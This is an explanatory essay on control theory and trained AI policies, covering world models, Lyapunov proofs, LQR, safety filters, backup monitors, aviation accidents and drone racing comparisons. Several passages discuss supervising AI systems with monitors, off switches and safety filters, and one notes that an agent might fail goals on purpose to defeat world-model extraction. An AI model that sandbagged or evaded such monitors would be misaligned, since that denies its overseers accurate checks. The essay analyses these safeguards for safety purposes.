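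The heated room allows a rough test of how much knowledge a gain contains. A gain of 0.4 is stable in any room, from one that loses all its warmth at every step to one that loses none. An engineer could therefore infer from the gain that the heater was connected the right way round, but could not recover the figure of 0.9, even approximately. The integral term contains more knowledge. Once the room has settled, this term supplies more heat the colder it is outside, so an engineer who knows the room can work out the outside temperature from it. The proportional controller has almost no model and misses its target, while the controller with an integral term has a model of one number and reaches it. The objection is therefore right that control doesn't require a model, but control without lasting error does, though the model can be very small.

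### Agents with many goals

AI researchers have had a similar dispute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from loops of perception and action alone. Developers have since trained many capable agents without giving them an explicit *world model*, a model that predicts how the environment will change after an action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, asked in *General agents contain world models* whether such agents learn one anyway.

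Their theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can consist of up to n steps in sequence, and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The agent need not be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules never change. Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in this estimate is at most

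√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an agent must choose between making a sticky door open at most three times in ten attempts and making it open more than three times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice is evidence of how likely the door is to open. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows down that probability. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that always achieves the best possible chance of success, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 at 201 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, the error is still at most 0.14 at 51 steps.

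Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals concern only the next state need no world model. We can't recover anything about the environment's probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. This fits the thermostat, which has one goal and reacts only to the present reading. Richens and colleagues sharply criticize Conant and Ashby's theorem because a regulator that took the same action in every state could satisfy it.

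They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof covers only agents that can see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Both results show only that an agent contains the information in a world model, not that it uses that information to plan.

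### Supervising something more complex than yourself

Ashby applied the law of requisite variety to politics. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted under the law to "just 1 man-power, and no more". In an exercise in the same book, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter, which makes 576,000 bits a day in total. This is less than 6 percent of the enemy's ten million, so complete regulation is impossible.

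On a pessimistic reading, people who supervise advanced AI systems are in the general's position. A system that writes code or sends messages around the clock can do more distinct things in a day than anyone can read about, let alone respond to. If the good regulator slogan were also true, the supervisors would need a model of the system, and nobody has a complete model of a network with billions of weights.

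But supervisors have to match only the variety that matters to their goal. In Ashby's account, a regulator succeeds if the outcome falls anywhere in an acceptable range. Keeping the temperature at exactly 20 degrees in eight kinds of weather takes eight heater settings, but keeping it between 17 and 20 takes only two. An off switch is an extreme example because it gives the same outcome whatever the machine was about to do. This single response can deal with millions of different dangers, as long as it is safe for the machine to stop.

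I find this reply convincing about the law itself, but the law concerns only the number of distinctions, not how hard they are to make.

A reviewer who approves or blocks each piece of code sends one bit, which is enough if all that matters is whether the code is safe. But deciding correctly may take more understanding than the reviewer has.

People can also control a complex system through another machine. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a controller chooses the target and a regulator deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control, however varied the disturbances are. Someone setting a thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, and a dictator with obedient officials could control more than one person could alone. This arrangement depends on the regulator doing what it is told. If the regulator is the AI system people are worried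 about, its own unwanted actions become disturbances too, and something else has to deal with them.

Richens and colleagues hope their method could help supervisors who know less about the environment than the agent does. The supervisors would extract the agent's world model and use it to check where the agent's plans are likely to lead. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the estimate from a perfect agent with 51-step goals could be wrong by 2 percentage points, twice the risk itself. The guarantee also might not cover an agent that failed some goals on purpose. The extracted model may also be too big to read, since even the test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 transition probabilities.

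## When can a controller be proved safe, and when does the proof mislead?

Supervisors who extracted a world model from an agent could use it to check the agent's plans one at a time, but control engineers often want a proof that covers every possible run of a machine. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the plant passes through, and a guarantee in control theory is a statement about every trajectory of a model, under stated assumptions.

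The heated room has such a guarantee. In the room's equation, a gain of 0.4 halves any deviation from the resting temperature at every step, whatever the starting temperature. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many starting temperatures. But the guarantee assumes up-to-date temperature readings, a heater strong enough to deliver the output the controller sets, and a room that loses a tenth of its warmth per step. The proof covers only the equation, so someone has to take measurements to find out whether the equation fits the room.

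### Proving that errors die out

Most plants are too complex for anyone to calculate every trajectory. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that doesn't require this. The engineer looks for an energy-like function V of the plant's state that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and falls along every trajectory. If such a *Lyapunov function* exists, the plant returns to its resting point from any start. The Stanford lecture *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026) uses the example of a weight on a spring with friction, where V is based on the total energy.

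For the room, V can be the square of the deviation from the resting temperature. With a gain of 0.4, each step cuts V to a quarter. The same V proves that this gain is stable no matter how much warmth the room loses. Each step multiplies the deviation by a number between −0.4 and 0.6, so V falls to at most 36 percent of its previous value. But nobody has a general method for finding V for complicated plants, and failing to find one does not prove that the plant is unstable.

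Ben Recht points out in *Advanced Simplicity* (2026) that gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a network's weights, is a form of integral control, because it acts on a running total of past gradients. Proofs that gradient descent converges also use Lyapunov functions, but they concern how the training error falls, not how the trained network behaves afterwards.

### Deriving a controller from a cost

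A Lyapunov function tests a controller that someone has already designed. With the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the designer instead chooses a quantity to minimize and derives the controller from it mathematically.

Let x now be the room's deviation from 20 degrees, and u the heat beyond the usual 2 units, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t). Each step costs x² + ru², where r is the price of heating relative to discomfort. The derivation works backwards from the final step. Suppose the lowest possible cost of all the later steps is px′², where x′ is the deviation when they begin. The controller should then choose u to minimise

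x² + ru² + p(0.9x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −Kx, with K = 0.9p/(r + p)

Substituting this u into the cost gives another multiple of x², with a new p equal to 1 + 0.81rp/(r + p). The same calculation repeats for the step before. With r = 1 and a final p of 1, the gain is 0.45 at the last step, 0.53 at the one before, and settles at about 0.54 for earlier steps. With r = 10, which penalizes heat ten times as heavily, it settles at 0.19.

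The method also works for plants with many variables. In *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook, the gain becomes the matrix (R + BᵀVB)⁻¹BᵀVA. A describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how actions affect it, and V and R replace p and r. Researchers have recently applied LQR to the numbers inside a running language model.

This simple solution is an exception. According to Recht's *Maximum Principles* (2026), working backwards is also practical when there are few states and actions, but is otherwise "effectively not implementable". Designers therefore adjust their problem until it resembles one they can solve. Recht compares this to reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where developers adjust the reward until the policy does what they intended.

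LQR also tolerates errors in the model. If the controller can measure the whole state and acts continuously, the loop stays stable with an actuator only a little over half as strong as the designer assumed, or many times stronger. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a set of lecture notes, describes these margins as holding for any linear plant and choice of costs that meet the standard conditions. The room's controller acts in discrete steps, so its margin is finite, but the heater could still be about 3.5 times as strong as expected before the temperature swings stopped dying out.

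### Staying inside a limit

A room under stable control can still become dangerously hot before it settles, so a safety proof usually has to show that the temperature stays within limits. One way is to calculate the *reachable set*, which contains every state the plant can reach under any permitted disturbance. For example, if the controller is u = 2 + 0.4(20 − x) and the outside temperature can be anything between −5 and 5 degrees at each step, the room's deviation from its target halves at every step, and the weather then shifts it by at most half a degree. A room that starts within 3 degrees of the target is within 2 degrees after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.25 after three. Once it is within 1 degree, it stays there for any sequence of outside temperatures in that range.

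Proving a controller safe is easy with one variable and very hard with many. A grid with 100 values for each variable has a million points with three variables and a trillion with six.

A *control barrier function* needs much less computation during operation, because it turns a limit into a rule about the next step. Suppose a machine moves along a track, and its position x must stay at or below 10. Let h = 10 − x be the distance left, and let h shrink by at most a quarter per step:

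h(t+1) ≥ 0.75h(t)

If h, the distance left to 10, starts out positive, it stays positive, because at least three quarters of it remains after each step. A *safety filter* applies this rule to another controller's proposed actions. At x = 6, h is 4, so it may shrink by 1. If a trained policy proposes a step of 3, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted step, which is 1. If the policy keeps proposing 3, the next steps are 0.75 and about 0.56, and the machine approaches 10 without reaching it. At x = −5, the filter would allow a step of 3, because h is 15 and a quarter of that is 3.75.

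The proof does not depend on the policy, so the machine stops short of 10 even if the policy is a network that nobody understands or one that has learned something dangerous. This makes filters attractive to use alongside training. However, the filter slows the machine down. The filtered machine needs 13 steps to get from 6 to 9.9, while the policy alone could do it in two.

The slow approach also gives some protection against errors. If the motor moves the machine 10 percent further than commanded, h shrinks by 27.5 percent per step instead of 25 percent, and the machine still stays below 10. A filter that let the machine use up all the remaining distance in one step would send it to 10.4. But if the sensor reads half a unit too low, the machine gradually approaches 10.5, whatever fraction is chosen. The filter must also be able to calculate h, which is easy for a position on a track but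 much harder for text, although researchers have tried barrier functions there too.

The example assumes that the machine can stop dead. Suppose instead that it has momentum, and that braking reduces its speed by at most 1 unit per step. At x = 6 with a speed of 3, full braking takes it to 8 and then 9, where it stops. With a speed of 4, full braking takes it to 9, then 11, then 12. Both machines are 4 units from the limit, but the faster one has already lost. For whole-number speeds v, a valid barrier function for this machine is

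h = 10 − x − v(v − 1)/2

which is the distance left after full braking. Engineers find such functions by calculating reachable sets backwards, from the forbidden states to all the states that can no longer avoid them.

### Backup controllers

Full braking is a controller simple enough to verify, so it can serve as a backup while an unverified controller runs the machine. A monitor checks each action the unverified controller proposes. It allows the action if the backup could still stop the machine safely afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the backup.

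For example, at x = 3 with a speed of 3, the policy might keep its speed and move to 6. Full braking would then stop the machine at 9, so the monitor allows the action. If the policy instead sped up to 4, the machine would move to 7 and full braking would stop it at 13, so the monitor blocks the action, and the backup applies the brakes. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the backup and the model of the brakes, so these are the parts engineers must verify.

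Aviation has long used backup controllers. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), based on a 1989 lecture, describes the X-29, a research aircraft too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic help. Three digital channels ran the aircraft and could outvote a faulty member. Three analog channels with very basic control laws served as backups. Voting cannot catch a mistake in software that all the channels share, so the backups had to be different. For the same reason, the Space Shuttle had four digital channels and a fifth of a different design.

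Engineers designed the main controllers on these aircraft rather than training them. Controllers that learn in operation make voting between channels harder. Stein considers a controller that adjusts itself during flight, with a copy running in each channel. Each copy learns from slightly different sensor noise, so the copies' outputs drift apart until healthy channels look faulty.

A backup also has to stay switched on. Before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, its operators disabled automatic shutdown circuits at least twice. Stein argues that if those circuits had been working, there would have been time to shut the reactor down and save the plant.

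### An optimal controller with no margin for error

LQR's tolerance of errors depends on measuring the whole state. Real sensors are noisy and usually measure only part of the state, so engineers add a *Kalman filter*, which estimates all of it by combining the readings with the model's predictions. The combination is called the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. If the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, no other controller has a lower average cost.

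In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that this controller has no guaranteed margin for error. His example has two quantities that both grow if left alone:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The prime marks a rate of change and w is a random disturbance. The controller can push only x₂, and its sensor reads only x₁, with some noise. The designer sets one number for how heavily to penalise error and another for how large a disturbance to expect. With both at 1, the loop is stable only if the actuator has between about 92 and 106 percent of its assumed strength. With both at 1,000, an actuator that is a tenth of a percent too strong makes the loop unstable. Whatever the two numbers are, the loop is unstable if the actuator is more than 6.25 percent too strong.

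The trouble comes from the Kalman filter's estimate of x₂, which it predicts partly from the controller's own commands, using the actuator strength in the model. If the real actuator is stronger, the estimate is wrong, and no sensor measures x₂ directly to correct it. The proof of optimality still holds, but only for a plant whose actuator has exactly the assumed strength.

Engineers had already seen the practical effects in a classified study, where an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Designers can often recover much of the lost margin by deliberately giving the Kalman filter false noise figures, but the controller is then no longer optimal. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

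### The trade-offs that no design removes

Sometimes the mathematics shows that no controller can do what the designer wants. The heated room is a mild example. With a gain of 0.4, feedback cuts the effect of lasting cold weather to a fifth. But if the weather alternates between slightly warm and slightly cold at every step, the same feedback makes the room's temperature swings about 27 percent larger than without it, because each correction arrives just as the weather reverses.

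Hendrik Bode found a general law about how feedback changes the effect of disturbances. The *sensitivity* at each frequency is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. In a stable loop around a stable plant, the logarithm of the sensitivity averages to zero over all frequencies, so any improvement at some frequencies brings an equal deterioration at others. If the plant is unstable, the average is above zero, so the total deterioration exceeds the total improvement. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

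In practice, a designer can't spread the amplification of disturbances thinly over very high frequencies, as theory allows, because the structure bends, computers sample at limited rates, and nobody knows exactly how the plant responds to very fast commands. The X-29 aircraft's instability grew at a rate of 6 per second, and its hardware could be trusted only up to about 40 radians per second. From these figures and the performance the designers wanted, Stein calculates that any controller would amplify some disturbances by at least 75 percent.

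Military rules required the X-29's control loop to have a 45-degree *phase margin*, which is the extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable. Stein's reconstruction of the best achievable loop reached 35 degrees. Several teams had worked on the aircraft with automated design tools, and they accepted this limit only late in the process, after heated arguments. The X-29 needed an exemption to fly, and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

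Stein also warns about actuators with limited strength. Suppose a quantity grows by a fifth at every step and the controller can push it back by at most 1 unit. The controller can bring it back from 4, but above 5 the quantity grows faster than the controller can reduce it. A proof that ignores the actuator's limit would imply that the controller can recover from any value. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable by design, crashed in 1989 when its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

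### Controllers that adjust themselves

An *adaptive* controller changes its own gains while it runs, which seems a natural answer to a wrong model. Stanford's lecture gives the example of pushing an object of unknown mass m along a desired path. The controller works with an estimate of the mass and adjusts it according to the tracking error. The proof uses the Lyapunov function

V = ½(ms² + e²/γ)

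where s measures the tracking error, e is the error in the estimated mass, and γ sets how fast the controller adapts. The adjustment rule makes V fall whenever s is not zero, so the tracking error dies out for any mass and any first guess. The estimate itself may never become correct, because a simple path does not give the controller enough information to find the true mass.

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved results like this for a wide range of adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined the proofs' assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The proofs required the designer to know certain facts about the plant's structure exactly, including how it responds to very fast signals. But real machines always have some fast vibration or lag that the model leaves out, and they are always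 subject to some disturbance, even if it is only electrical hum from the mains.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant with a small amount of fast, well-damped behaviour that the controller's design ignored. They set a constant target and added a regular disturbance a quarter the size of the target. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The gain drifted because the disturbance kept the error from reaching zero, and the adaptation rule kept changing the gain while any error remained.

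A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take about four times as long, so an engineer could run a long test and stop before anything went wrong. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control.

Later designs dealt with much of this. One remedy is to stop adapting when the error is small, like Ashby's homeostat, which stopped searching once its magnets were within their limits. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists a series of such modifications, followed by wide industrial use and adaptive systems with guaranteed margins.

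### The X-15 crash

People often cite the X-15 rocket plane crash of November 15, 1967, which killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams, as an example of adaptive control going wrong. The aircraft was the only one of the three X-15s whose controller set its own gains. A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* repeats one NASA report's conclusion that the aircraft crashed because of "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

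*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, NASA's later reconstruction by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a more complicated account. It traces the start of the trouble to an experiment's motor that nobody had tested for flight conditions. A minute after launch, the motor started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on and the data sent to the ground became erratic. The nose drifted to the right while Adams worked through a full schedule of experiments, and ground control told him he was in "real good shape". Half a minute later he reported a spin.

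The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. The adaptive controller, which was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, then drove the control surfaces back and forth at full speed, and 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted at the first clear signs of malfunction.

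The controller was therefore the last in a series of causes, and it had worked on earlier flights. The crash is better evidence about backups than about misleading proofs, since the general stability proofs that Rohrs and colleagues criticised came about a decade later. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, and apparently forgot. This safeguard was weak because it depended on an overloaded pilot remembering a switch. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, called the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

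### Recht's criticism and the safety record

In *At least it's an ethos?* (March 2026), Recht argues that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". He says nobody can calculate the optimal controller for problems of any real complexity. When measurements are noisy, computer scientists believe that at best the problem has no efficient general solution, and at worst no algorithm can solve it at all. Designers therefore have to approximate, and can no longer be sure which problem their controller is solving. They could use LQR instead, which has an exact answer, but Doyle's example shows that it can lose its robustness once the controller has to estimate the state. Some methods include the model's errors in the calculation, but they are difficult and few students learn them.

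Recht adds that minimising a cost function sacrifices whatever the designer forgot to include. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

Doyle's plant supports the point about interpretability. Anyone can read the two numbers and see what the designer wanted. But no one could tell from the figure of 1,000 alone that a tenth of a percent of extra actuator strength will make the loop unstable. Predicting the machine's behaviour therefore requires doing the stability calculation as well as reading the specification.

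Certified control systems nevertheless have a good record. In 2003, Stein wrote that the Boeing 777 and, after a shaky start, the Airbus A320 had strong safety records. Both are *fly-by-wire* aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Their records are evidence that people can trust their lives to feedback control, but they don't show that the proofs made the aircraft safe. The A320's four channels also used two brands of processor, and different teams wrote their software in different languages. Engineers take such precautions because they expect some of their reasoning to be wrong, which is close to what Recht recommends.

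Recht's criticism is also limited to optimal control, and the filter on the track doesn't optimise anything over the long run. The criticism doesn't apply to Bode's law either, which showed that no controller could give the X-29 its required margins. Using the law earlier would have saved the design teams a lot of effort. In *Small World Models* (2026), Recht discusses two plants that look alike without feedback but behave catastrophically differently with it. He doubts that such cases are a widespread problem, at least for small robots.

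Certification has failed too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On each aircraft, an automatic function had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The function followed its programmed logic, as the filter on the track does when its sensor reads half a unit too low.

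## How do designed controllers and trained policies compare on the same physical task?

Researchers have compared designed controllers and trained policies on the same machines and tasks, using simulated bodies, racing drones and walking robots, and neither method performed better in every case. These direct comparisons are needed because proofs and accident records don't show whether a trained network would have flown the same aircraft better.

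### Ten measurements against thousands

Designed controllers do best when the system they control is simple. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht compared ways of pushing an object to a target position without knowing in advance how the object responds to force. The model-based method pushed the object at random for ten time steps, fitted a linear model to the measurements, and derived a nearly optimal LQR controller from that model. *Policy gradient*, a common type of reinforcement learning, fits no model. It tries random variations of the policy and shifts towards those that score better. It needed thousands of times as much data, even though it had only two numbers to find.

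Recht's other example was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each of which gets 1 percent further from its target temperature at every step unless something cools it. If the fitted model estimates this growth as slightly negative, the controller treats the source as one that cools by itself and cools it too little. The plain model-based method often made this mistake and let the temperatures drift further and further from their targets. A version that allowed for errors in the fitted model avoided it. The methods without a model still performed far worse after 5,000 iterations, and Recht judged that they were unsafe and needed a lot of data.

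Both examples have linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the case that LQR solves exactly. They show how much a correct assumption about the plant helps, but an assumption this simple would be wrong for most robots.

### Simple policies that learned to walk

Walking is harder because the dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground. Researchers often test reinforcement learning on simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the task is to move forward as far and as fast as possible. Most of them used neural networks as policies. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) instead used a linear policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of measurements of the body's state, as in an LQR controller.

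Their training method was also very simple. Let M be the table of weights and δ a small random change to it. The method runs the body once with M + δ and once with M − δ, and compares the two rewards, r₊ and r₋. It then updates the weights:

M ← M + step size × (r₊ − r₋) × δ

In practice it averages over many random changes and rescales the measurements and steps.

On a one-legged hopper, the linear policy reached the target score after 1,973 attempts, while a neural network trained with a method called TRPO needed 10,000. On a four-legged body, the linear policy needed 20,800 attempts and the network needed 73,500. The network needed fewer attempts on a two-legged walker, with 14,250 against the linear policy's 24,000. On a running body called the half-cheetah, a newer neural-network method scored more than twice as high as the linear policy. On the simulated humanoid, half of the runs with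 the linear policy reached the target within 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine, while TRPO took about a day.

The result is evidence that these tasks didn't need large networks. Training still chose all the weights, so the result isn't evidence that the tasks could be done without training, and it shouldn't count as a win for designed control.

Recht concluded from this finding that the tests were easier than people had believed, and that successful policies seemed to exploit the simulator's approximations instead of learning a reasonable way to walk. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from 100 random starting points, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Only about 20 percent of runs succeeded on the two-legged walker. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) proposed an even simpler comparison, in which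 the joints follow a fixed rhythm regardless of the robot's state.

Designed controllers had also handled these bodies years earlier. According to Recht, the tasks were originally a test for *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a model to plan several actions ahead, takes the first one, measures the result and plans again. The repeated measurements let MPC keep the humanoid upright even with a poor model, and in Recht's view the humanoid walked considerably better under MPC than under the trained policies.

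### Why the trained drone won

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, carried out a much more demanding comparison. The task was to fly a drone through seven gates in the right order as quickly as possible, and they tried three controllers:

- *Trajectory tracking* spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight in advance, including where the drone should be at each moment. MPC then tries to keep the drone on this schedule.
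- *Contouring control* also follows a planned path, but without a fixed schedule. MPC trades progress along the path against distance from it.
- The trained policy is a network with two layers of 256 units and no planned path. Its reward at each step is the distance it has gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. A crash costs 10 points.

The two designed controllers used a simplified model of the drone for planning, and the policy used the same model for training. Song and colleagues then tested all three in a simulator based on that model, in a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone. The table shows average lap times, with success rates in brackets.

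| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic simulator | no finish (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | no finish (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when its model was accurate, but it failed when the model was inaccurate. The fastest possible flight uses all available thrust at all times, which leaves the controller no spare thrust for corrections. When this method was used on the real drone, the drone crashed immediately after launch.

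The designed controllers can fly reliably at lower speeds. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a reduced thrust limit completed every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control took 5.8 seconds a lap after an expert tuned it at the track. The trained policy was faster than both without any tuning on the real drone, though its 85 percent success rate was lower than the tracker's.

Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning had won because it was better at optimising or because it had a better objective. They trained a policy to follow the same planned flight as the tracker, with the same cost function. Both failed in the realistic simulator, and the policy followed the plan less accurately than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to follow the plan and another to make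 progress towards the gates. Only the second succeeded in the realistic simulator.

They concluded that training won because it optimised a better objective. A tracker that falls behind schedule steers to catch up, even if that means cutting a corner into a gate. A policy trained on the gate-based reward can take any route that still works from the drone's current position. Classical optimal control can't optimise this reward directly because the reward is too irregular a function of the drone's state, so designers give the drone a path to follow instead. *Maximum Principles* describes this habit of changing a problem until a solver can handle it, and here it made the drone perform worse.

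The trained policy didn't optimise the real goal, lap time, either. Lap time gives too little feedback early in training, so training rewarded distance gained towards the next gate instead, which was a better substitute than a fixed schedule.

After ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation, the policy also beat three professional human pilots, two of them world champions in different leagues. But 36 cameras around the arena gave it almost exact position data, and it reacted with less delay than the humans. It also relied on a designed controller, a faster conventional loop that carried out the thrust and rotation rates the network chose.

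### Giving the classical controller a fair chance

Many studies have reported that trained policies fly drones better than classical controllers. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found that some of these comparisons were unfair. Researchers had optimised the policy for the score they would report, but tuned the classical controller by hand, sometimes for hovering when the test was fast flight. Some also left out the part of the classical controller that uses the upcoming path.

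Kunapuli and colleagues gave the classical controller and the trained policy the same objective, practice tasks and information about the path ahead. The classical controller had two nested feedback loops with eight adjustable gains. The neural networks in the training set-up had about 276,000 adjustable parameters, and training took 200 million simulated steps, or about half an hour on one graphics processor. They ran all the tests in simulation.

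On an ordinary drone following a curving path, the trained policy scored 14.2 out of 15 and the classical controller 13.4. With an arm attached, the classical controller scored 13.8 and the policy 13.6, a small difference given how much the scores varied between flights. The classical controller's error shrank to zero over time. The policy recovered faster from a bad start but then stayed slightly off target, much as the proportional controller left the heated room at 16 degrees.

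The fast recovery matters more when the job allows less time. When the drone had to catch a thrown ball within about 1.1 seconds, the best policy caught every ball and the classical controller caught 37 percent. With 2 seconds, the policy caught 99 percent and the controller 97 percent.

The methods also tolerated different kinds of modelling error. When the drone's weight and thrust varied by up to 20 percent, the policy performed better than the classical controller. But when training left out the time motors take to change speed, the policy's score fell to 2.9 with realistic motors, probably because it had learned to switch them abruptly between extremes. A classical controller tuned with the same omission still scored 12.7. When training included this delay, the policy scored 13.1 and was ahead again.

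These results fit Song and colleagues' explanation. In a race, the planned path is a poor substitute for the goal. When the task is to follow a given path, the classical controller already has the right objective, and most of the trained policy's advantage disappears.

### Racing without outside help

The Abu Dhabi races removed the cameras around the arena. In April 2025, teams of AI researchers flew identical drones through two laps of an 11-gate course, using one forward camera and the drone's own motion sensors. A team from Delft University of Technology won the time trial and then a knockout tournament against human champions. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, report a best time of 16.56 seconds. Human pilots who finished in the later rounds took about 19 to 21 seconds. (The published results give no finishing time for either drone in the final.)

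Delft's policy had three layers of 64 neurons, making it smaller than Song's, and it sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional control loop underneath. But it relied on a Kalman filter to estimate the drone's position. In sharp turns the accelerometers exceeded their limit and gave wildly wrong readings, which made the filter's estimates wrong and caused crashes. The team fixed this by comparing the readings with a physical model of the drone and using the model's prediction whenever the two differed too much. The policy that won the time trial had crashed in two of four flights without this correction, and completed all three flights with it. Three flights are very few, but when the team replayed data from a crash, the corrected filter also tracked the drone accurately into the gate.

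*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry, which had separate planning and control modules and reached 43 km/h in the time trial. Delft's drone reached about 100 km/h. The teams' vision systems also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the controllers alone.

Delft's faster policies were less reliable. Its most reliable one took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 percent of 43 flights, and hardware or development problems caused most of the failures. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it didn't reproduce the errors the drone made in estimating its position from camera images. Errors in predicting crashes are more worrying than errors in lap times when simulation is used as safety evidence.

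A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next final in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how he waited for a mistake by the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and won the best-of-nine match. The contest rewarded consistency, and TII's drone lost despite having set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

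### Walking robots and the layers underneath

Legged robots have moved from designed control towards training over the past few years. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have walked more than 250,000 km in factories, mines and nuclear plants. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the company's legged robots historically used model predictive control (MPC). It describes MPC controllers as intuitive and easy to debug, but they work well only when their model behaves like the real robot, which is hard to achieve when feet slip or the ground gives way.

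Training can expose a policy to thousands of slippery floors in simulation. *CTBC* (2025) traces the shift to trained policies to 2019 work by Hwangbo and colleagues, and mentions a later policy that trained in 20 minutes and then made a real robot walk without further adjustment. Model-predictive control (MPC) has also improved. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) used a standard MPC algorithm to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and to control a full-sized humanoid in real time.

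A robot with a trained policy often still has classical feedback in its joints. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) gives the usual rule:

τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the angle of a joint, q̇ is how fast it is turning, and τ is the torque the motor applies. The policy network outputs only a, the target angle, and a feedback loop with two gains follows that set point.

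The most informative test of such combinations used ANYmal, a four-legged robot. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) combined a model-based planner, which chooses where each foot should land, with a trained policy that moves the legs. It compared this hybrid with two model-based controllers and two trained ones.

The model-based controllers could cross stepping stones in simulation, but on a real floor, the robot stepped into a hidden gap and fell. A fully trained policy was good at recovering from surprises but failed to cross a visible gap of only 10 cm. A policy that practices at random rarely finds the few safe footholds on such terrain, so it gets little reward to learn from. A hybrid of the two recovered from the hidden gap in all five attempts, crossed the 10 cm gap in all ten, and crossed a row of four 60 cm gaps on every attempt.

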